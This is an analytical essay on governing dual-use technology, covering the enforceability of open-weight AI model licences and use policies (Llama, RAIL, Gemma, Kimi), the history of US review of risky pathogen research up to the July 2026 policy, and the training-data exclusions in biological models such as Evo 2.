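A developer that publishes a model's weights can't lock out users who break the rules, as UK Biobank can on its platform, so it usually relies on a licence, which gives people permission to use and copy the model on certain conditions. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, a list of things users may not do. Such a policy allows everything it doesn't forbid, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that regulators list a model's permitted purposes. The best-known policy of this kind covers Llama, Meta's family of language models.

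### What the Llama terms require

A person accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the model. They may then use, modify and redistribute the weights free of charge, unless their company had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. They must also obey Meta's acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates by reference. If they breach the policy, Meta can terminate the licence, and they must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California.

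Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits many things that are already crimes, such as fraud, terrorism and the exploitation of children. It also prohibits some lawful activities, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company, which is not allowed to use Llama to manage a city's grid. The licence matters most for uses like this, because there may be no law against them.

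The policy also forbids inferring information about people's health without a legal right to do so. An employer who had Llama search interview transcripts for signs of depression might breach it, even though the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover written text. But similar terms would probably not have kept Whisper out of hospitals, because the policy forbids practising medicine without a licence and Nabla's customers were licensed clinicians. OpenAI's warning had even less force because it was only in the model card, which is not an enforceable contract, as Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out.

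### How restrictions pass to derivatives

A ban on certain uses achieves little if someone can fine-tune the model and release the result without the ban. Meta requires anyone who distributes Llama or a derivative to include a copy of the licence. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) also address this problem. They grew out of *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed that developers use their intellectual property rights to forbid harmful uses of their work.

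The image generator Stable Diffusion has a RAIL licence that forbids uses such as giving medical advice. If a studio fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw book covers and releases the new model, it has to impose the same ban on its users, who have to impose it on theirs. All RAIL licences require derivatives to carry the original restrictions, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). The restrictions reach later users only if everyone in the chain passes them on, and most developers who released models trained on the MS-Celeb-1M dataset did not pass on its non-commercial terms.

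McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) counted the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*. They found that 12.1% of models had licences that forbid certain uses, including Llama's, and 61.5% had standard open-source licences. These must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had any licence, because 61.5% of all the models would be over a million. They also found almost no tools for detecting breaches. A scanner may reveal that a company's software contains a particular model, but it may not show what the company uses the model for.

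### The events of November 2024

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science of China's People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer questions on military subjects (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). They used the version with 13 billion weights and described the work in a paper that June. They called the result ChatBIT and hoped to use later versions for strategic planning and command decisions.

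Llama 2's terms prohibited military use, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized". It is unclear whether ChatBIT ever entered service or gave the military much it didn't already have. The team used only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean".

The case is better evidence about enforcement than about danger. The breach became public because the researchers described it in a published paper, which Reuters reported on about five months later. Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what people enter into a downloaded model or what they get back. If the team hadn't published, Meta would probably never have known. Once it knew, it could declare the licence terminated, but it couldn't delete the weights, and a Californian judgment would have been of little use against a Chinese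 military institute.

On 4 November Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that wide adoption of American open models served the country's security and economy. The announcement came three days after the Reuters report, but the number of partners suggests that Meta had been preparing it for longer.

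Meta kept its ban on military use but left room for exceptions. The policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still prohibits military use, but in its FAQ Meta invites government agencies and others to request exceptions case by case. The public terms therefore don't show which military uses Meta allows. Meta could permit a new purpose for Llama whenever it chose, without applying anything like the GDPR's compatible-use test, and nobody else had a say under the licence.

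*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that companies like Meta can add restrictions to future licences at any time, but a stricter policy probably wouldn't bind people who already have the weights. The Llama 4 licence has no clause that lets Meta change the terms. Meta edited the posted Llama 3 licence in August 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists new web addresses as the only changes.

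### What 500 model cards contain

Llama's terms are unusually thorough. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each model card for words associated with 12 kinds of risk and recorded whether the model had a licence and an acceptable use policy.

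| | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The keyword counts probably make the cards look more informative than they are. Chae and colleagues found words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256 cards, but their list includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that merely praised a model's reasoning capabilities would count. They acknowledge that many safety sections contain only general warnings and don't describe what the developer tested or how the model failed. How much a card disclosed depended on who made the model and had almost nothing to do with how many people downloaded it.

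The count of use policies is more reliable. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of banned uses is legally incompatible with this licence. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, deliberately bars them from restricting the fields in which a work can be used.

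Chae and colleagues conclude that a model's card, use policy and licence have to work together. The card should describe where the model came from and how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it. The use policy should state what users may not do, and the licence should make the policy binding. They drafted a card template and a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. These would remove the contradiction in Qwen's terms and make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. They would do little to help detect misuse, and Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits over breaches are difficult. They also want websites such as Hugging Face to make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They have no evidence yet that any of this reduces misuse, and leave that question to future studies.

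### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A developer's legal position depends heavily on whether copyright protects weights. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to a licence. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights probably have no such protection in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an algorithm sets the billions of values. Copyright also doesn't cover purely functional things, such as procedures or methods of operation.

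Copyright protects compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though nobody writes them by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that this protection doesn't extend to weights, because compiled software is a translation of code a programmer wrote and weights are not. This seems right, but there is still no settled precedent.

If copyright doesn't protect a model, the developer has to rely on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website clearly agreed, but someone who downloaded a derivative of the model from a stranger may never have seen the terms. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Some courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful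 uses to survive such challenges somewhat better than bans on building a competing model.

The licence also leaves enforcement to the developer, which may have little reason to sue. Many people have used open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, although almost all the licences prohibit it. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its use restrictions. The San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had misused open models in this way, but the case relied on California's business law rather than on a licence.

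A developer has hardly any remedy against an anonymous user who breaks the licence, because it doesn't know whom to sue. It can ask websites to take down copies of the model. In March 2023, when unofficial copies of the first Llama model were circulating, Meta sent copyright notices to the websites hosting them, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses are harmful and ban them by statute. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, and a public authority can enforce it even if the developer takes no action. Anonymous users would still be hard to catch, but the police can at least compel a website to hand over its records.

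### Companies and hosting platforms

The terms work better on businesses, which are identifiable and have assets and lawyers. Databricks, a company that lets customers run models on its servers, lists each model's licence and use policy in its documentation and makes customers responsible for complying with them. Meta doesn't license Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. Its FAQ covers detailed questions about who may use them, including whether an employee who lives in the EU may do so for an employer based elsewhere. The need for such advice suggests that companies do not ignore the licence.

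The military exception is also evidence that the ban had some effect. Lockheed Martin could have downloaded Llama as easily as the Chinese researchers did, but a defence contractor that ignored Meta's terms would have risked being sued and losing its business relationship with Meta. The ban probably restrained American contractors more than the Chinese military, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would want.

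A developer can also protect its income by restricting how businesses use its model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence it wrote itself. Willison (2026) quotes a clause that applies to companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. These companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. This clause should be much easier to enforce than a ban on disinformation, because a company selling access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it.

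### The leading open-weight models of 2026

Most of the leading open-weight models now have licences that forbid no particular use. Overviews by Build Fast with AI (2026), LLM Gateway (*9 Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026 (Compared)*, 2026) and Intelligibberish (*Open Source AI Wins*, 2026) list the models' licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences with very few conditions.

| Model | Developer | Licence |
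|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Its own, with the revenue clause |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | MIT |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Its own, with the use policy |

Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and put its weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, had expected it to become the world's best open-weight model and reported that Moonshot planned to use an open licence.

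Google and DeepSeek have dropped use restrictions from their newer models. Google had a prohibited use policy for earlier Gemma models, and said it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0 to make developers' rights and responsibilities clear. Intelligibberish says executives who would reject a model with ambiguous terms will approve Apache 2.0, so a developer that keeps its restrictions may lose customers to one that doesn't. DeepSeek's earlier licence banned military use, as Llama's does, but a military research institute could fine-tune DeepSeek V4 without breaking its licence.

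## Pathogen experiments and the review of dual-use research

Oversight of dual-use research begins when a scientist plans an experiment or applies for funding, whereas a developer whose licence forbids a use can object only after somebody has broken the licence. The United States built its system around research on viruses and bacteria that could help protect people from disease but also help somebody cause it.

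### The mousepox result

Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra wanted a new way to control mice, which are a serious pest in Australia. They altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. In 2001 they reported that the altered virus had unexpectedly killed mice that would normally survive the infection, including many they had vaccinated.

Mousepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the fear that terrorists could use the same techniques to create more virulent or vaccine-resistant smallpox. A reviewer who read the team's plan in advance would have had little reason to stop it, because it was a pest control project using a virus harmless to humans, and the dangerous knowledge came only with the result.

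In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the biologist Gerald Fink, recommended that scientists and officials review "experiments of concern" before the work began. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, credit NSABB with helping to establish the term "dual use research of concern".

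### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu sometimes infects people but doesn't pass easily from one person to another. By 2011 two teams had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for human respiratory disease. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. Fouchier had already sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*, when the government asked NSABB whether the journals should publish them.

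In December 2011 NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government passed this on as a non-binding request. The editors were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for instance to recognise dangerous mutations in viruses from wild birds. The government had no system ready for doing this.

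In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, but it lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The World Health Organization brought together a group of mostly flu specialists in Geneva, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, which explained the findings and their public health value more fully. It now supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

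NSABB came in too late to have good options. The viruses existed, the teams knew how to make them, and several editors and referees had read the papers. Reviewers who see a proposal before anyone funds it can ask for a different experiment, rather than just cuts to the finished paper.

The benefit to the public is also still unclear. Two of the sources that GAO reviewed described the H5N1 studies as significant because they identified the types of mutation that could let the virus spread between people. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, seven thought it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the experts were evenly split on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. None of the sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research, although one raised the possibility that it had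 caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers therefore have to weigh an uncertain benefit against an accident or attack that may never happen but could kill a great many people.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while NSABB was reconsidering the two papers. It told federal agencies to review the research they funded for projects that met two conditions. A project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax or highly pathogenic bird flu. It also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to a vaccine. If officials could reasonably anticipate that someone might misuse the results to do serious harm, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk.

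A second policy, in September 2014, made universities and other research institutions partly responsible for reviewing research. Those that received federal money for life sciences and worked with any of the 15 agents had to set up an institutional review entity, a committee that checks the institution's own projects for dual-use research.

A list lets a scientist quickly tell whether the policy might apply. But the list left out mousepox, so the experiment that started the debate would have escaped review even if an American laboratory had done it with federal money. It also left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

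NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. The public can't tell how many of these counted as dual-use research of concern. Health agencies report the outcomes of their reviews to the White House but do not publish them. GAO recommended in January 2026 that they release more, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, neither agreed nor disagreed.

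### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It planned to work out better rules during the pause. Such experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, a broad term for altering an organism so that it acquires or strengthens a trait. Most gain-of-function research is routine biology, and the argument is about the small part that could make a dangerous pathogen worse.

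People still dispute what the pause covered. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH continued to fund gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that the experiments there did not meet the definition.

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the framework required funding agencies such as NIH to refer a proposal to an HHS panel if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This category covered only enhanced versions of pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation, which was not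 binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

The panel had reviewed three proposals by January 2023 and four by July 2025. GAO reports that researchers modified three of the projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable, and that HHS did not fund the fourth. Britschgi's statement that the panel let almost all projects proceed without modification is hard to reconcile with this official record. The panel seems to have made a difference to the very few projects it reviewed.

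GAO's 2023 audit identified a likely reason, which was that NIH and other agencies decided what to refer without a definition of "reasonably anticipated". The audit found that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*), so HHS couldn't be sure it was reviewing everything it should. Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* summarises the remedies, which were to write a standard for the phrase and to tell the public who sat on the panel and how it reached decisions. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

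NSABB thought the definition of the pathogens was also too narrow. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* quotes the board's warning that the emphasis on high transmissibility combined with high virulence "could result in overlooking some research". The board wanted the framework to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible.

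In 2022 Boston University scientists altered the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. The university and NIH read the rules differently. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission first, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal than the original strain, contrary to alarming headlines. But the scientists learned this by doing the experiment, and the framework was meant to have somebody consider the possible results beforehand.

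### A policy that lasted one day short of a year

The White House tried to fix these problems in May 2024 with a single policy for both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy replaced the list of 15 agents with a much longer one. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal that many scientists had opposed.

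The first reactions were favourable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter control of this research, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He considered it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects under review. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, an opinion article in the *New York Times* called the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science. The policy covered only work that the US government funded, so the article also urged Congress to extend it to all research.

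The people who would have to apply the policy found it much less clear. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants supported the aims but described key terms as undefined or inconsistent, and said funding agencies hadn't explained what a risk plan or an inspection should involve. One said staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would apply the same rules and reach opposite results. The participants were invited, so they may not represent the profession, but they included many of the people scientists would have asked for advice.

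The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and, as Gillum and colleagues describe it, rescinded the policy. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a June notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else.

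In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Work on viruses had prompted the order, but Britschgi reports that the list contained almost no research on them, and that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to including bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. One of those critics, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, accused NIH's virology staff of "failing to report" the dangerous projects they oversaw, and counted dozens of continuing projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu that should have stopped. NIH said at the time that it strongly supported the order.

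The White House missed its September deadline by more than ten months.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, but the White House released it on 28 July. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies relied mostly on review and extra precautions.

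The policy is concerned with seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
- making it resistant to preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
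- generating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change is that they no longer apply only to listed agents. A "biological agent" can now be almost any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. The first outcome also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

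The rules cover research tied to one of the seven outcomes only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or heavy losses in farming. Federal agencies may not fund a project that meets this condition and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes. If a project meets the condition but has only the potential to produce such an outcome, agencies may fund it after a review. The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

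Under the policy, research has the "potential" to produce an outcome only if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. This is an improvement on "reasonably anticipated", which HHS never defined. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", so the threshold for the ban is much less clear than the threshold for review.

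Suppose a university team wants funding to study why some tuberculosis bacteria survive treatment. The lead researcher must first decide whether the project could make the bacteria more resistant and whether serious consequences could follow, then attest to the answer in writing. If the answer is no, the application can proceed without a special review, but a university official must certify that it is accurate, and the funding agency must check the attestation before awarding money.

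If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher and the university's institutional review entity analyse the risks and benefits before they apply. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the entity prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to show how the team will change its experiments to avoid dangerous gain-of-function research, and it can't propose doing that prohibited research more safely. It can also include cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory, and notice to journals before the team submits a paper.

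The agency sends these documents to an independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or 30 days in a public health or agricultural emergency or if the research is critical to national security. The agency then decides. Federal agencies establish the panel, and its members include officials as well as outside experts, so it is more independent of the research team and the funding agency than of the government. Britschgi notes that campaigners for tighter rules want oversight entirely outside the department that pays for the research, which would require an act of Congress.

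During a project, researchers must continually check whether their work still fits its classification, and the institutional review entity checks approved plans at least once a year. If the team finds that an unreviewed project could have a dangerous outcome, it should stop, analyse the risks and inform the agency. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the team must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours, whether or not the panel approved the project.

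The panel may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but the policy sets no minimum. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Failing to recognise a dangerous result can bring the same penalty as failing to report one. Agencies must also state in their awards that compliance is material to payment. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who obtains money through a false statement.

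### How far agencies have carried it out

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review panel. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance for research institutions, although another passage allows 180 days for agencies' guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities and start annual training.

Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, includes no guidance under the policy in its entries up to 16 November, and advises institutions to keep watching for it. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once the guidance and the panel are in place, and agencies can then process the flagged projects under the new rules. NIH's policy page still describes those projects as paused. Some tuberculosis researchers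 have therefore waited more than a year for a review to decide whether their work was dangerous.

The panel may also have far more to review than the old one. HHS reviewed four projects in about seven years under the 2017 framework, when the definition was narrow and agencies referred few projects. If scientists report even a small share of all research on harmful microbes, the panel could receive four projects in a week, and the 90-day target would be hard to meet.

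### What the new test would have caught

The ferret experiments would be easy to classify under the 2026 policy. Both teams set out to make H5N1 spread in a way it had not spread before, so NIH could not have funded them, and the disputed papers would probably not have been written.

Mousepox is a harder case and a better test of a rule for unexpected results. The virus counts as a biological agent because it harms mice. But experts would not have expected the outcome, so a researcher could honestly have attested that the project had no dangerous potential. The duty to halt would have applied once the vaccinated mice began to die. Overcoming a vaccine falls under one of the seven outcomes, and the policy counts an "information hazard" as a serious consequence. The team would therefore have had good reason to stop and call the agency within a day.

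This is a considerable improvement on a single review before funding, because it gives officials time to consider an unexpected result before the scientists extend it or write it up. But the scientists still know the result, and the policy gives the government little control over what happens next. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but journals need only "consider" extra review for such papers. A mitigation plan can require scientists to warn a journal before they submit, but a team that expected no danger wouldn't have one when the unexpected result came. The government and the journals might well repeat the argument of 2011.

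Reviewing research by its possible outcomes also covers new pathogens before officials list them. Listing can be slow, and HHS did not add certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to its register of tightly controlled agents until November 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list to the potential consequences of research. However, scientists can no longer check a list to find out whether their work needs review.

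### Disputed definitions

Critics think the policy leaves too much to judgment. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that it defines the prohibited research so broadly that it will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM would rather the government invested in safer laboratories and better training. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, told *Science* that this one was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

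Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and generally favours stricter rules. Even so, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". This seems the most accurate criticism. Much ordinary medicine involves studying how germs resist drugs or evade immunity, and only a prediction about likelihood and social harm, on which two honest experts could easily differ, separates it from prohibited research. Guidance with worked examples, which participants in the 2024 workshop requested, would help, and agencies could base some of the examples on the 40 suspended projects.

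Supporters reply that the policy doesn't ban the development of medical products or countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them against its risks. But a scientist has to get through the review to benefit from this, and a small laboratory may choose another subject instead of waiting three months for a decision that could go against it.

### Researchers who screen themselves

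The researcher who wants to do an experiment is the first to judge whether it raises dual-use concerns, much as a company applies the GDPR's compatible-use test to its own plans. Researchers know their work best, but they also have the most to lose if the answer is yes. Gillum and colleagues cite a study by Basbug and others, which found that senior scientists with high standing often resist safety requirements, so compliance varies between laboratories.

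The policy has stronger checks on self-assessment than the GDPR. Several people besides the researcher have to look at each attestation, a random audit can uncover a false one, and a university can be punished for an employee's violation. How well these checks work will depend on how many audits the panel carries out, because researchers who don't expect one may be more tempted to answer "no" about borderline work. The 2025 suspension is a warning, because if Ebright is right, officials as well as scientists failed to report the obvious cases.

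### Research without federal money

A company that takes no federal money can carry out an experiment that NIH may not fund. The policy only "strongly encourages" such organisations to adopt equivalent procedures. It states that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding and contracts later, but this is a weak deterrent for a business that wants neither.

Institutions that do receive federal life sciences money must assess all their research against the definitions, including work that a charity or company pays for, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to their main federal funder each year. A case like Boston University's would be harder to miss. But the funding ban does not apply to privately funded work, and the university is only encouraged to stop it.

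Federal regulations on certain dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, apply to anyone who possesses or transfers them, including privately funded laboratories. These regulations also depend on a list, so they don't cover a microbe that becomes dangerous only during the experiment.

The government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that it needs new legislation to stop every American organisation from doing dangerous gain-of-function research. It has left the question of private funding to a working group. Participants in the 2024 workshop feared that rules tied to federal money would push research into less regulated places, in the United States or abroad. A stricter ban makes this more likely, because scientists who might once have accepted extra precautions in return for a grant can no longer get one for this research.

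## Biological AI models and the limits of laboratory review

The July 2026 policy barely regulates purely computational research, even when scientists use a computer to design a new biological agent. This matters more now that AI models can predict and write genetic sequences. Developers train biological foundation models mainly on biological data, such as DNA or proteins, instead of ordinary text. One of the largest that anyone can download is Evo 2, which Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities.

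### What Evo 2 learned and what its makers left out

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. The larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. The training data had no labels for what genes do. But evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so the model usually rates them as improbable, and scientists can use its ratings to estimate which genetic variants cause disease.

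Arc Institute put Evo 2's weights, code and training data online in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in March 2026. By then people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, according to Arc's *Evo 2*. Researchers have used Evo 2 to study genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease and to classify mutations in farm animals. Arc's own scientists adapted it to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. They tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Another team found that Evo 2 can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 can, although many people had assumed that this ability depended on a property of human language.

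A model that can design viruses that infect bacteria might, with different training data, help someone design viruses that infect people. Brixi and colleagues therefore left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of Evo 2's training data. When they tested the model, it predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and its ratings of mutations in human viruses were unrelated to the effects that laboratories had measured. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from these viruses, the results were effectively random. Later training can restore some of what developers leave out, as Brixi and colleagues caution.

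The exclusion was voluntary, and developers of other models have made different choices. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was also trained without viral sequences, but *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, was trained with them. Its developers considered the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they were assessing the risk of their own project.

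### Where the 2026 policy draws the line

The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so it could have covered models like Evo 2. Instead, the U.S. Government wrote that purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", such as a laboratory in a country of concern. Read literally, this exempts such research only from the ban, but the preceding sentence applies the policy to proposals to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work, which implies that the computational work itself doesn't need review either.

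Suppose a university uses a federal grant to train a model of how flu viruses evolve. It could do this and publish the weights without special review. But if its scientists then asked for money to make a more transmissible virus that the model had designed, NIH could not fund the experiment.

There are good reasons to limit review to laboratory work. A sequence in a file can't infect anyone, and most designs fail when somebody makes them, as most of Arc's bacteriophage designs did even though each had only 11 genes. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, notes that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. The limit is also easy to apply, because researchers know whether their project involves living material. Including computational biology would greatly increase the new review panel's workload, and most of the extra projects would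 be harmless. The government also wants more of this research. Its Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, has biotechnology among its priorities (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*).

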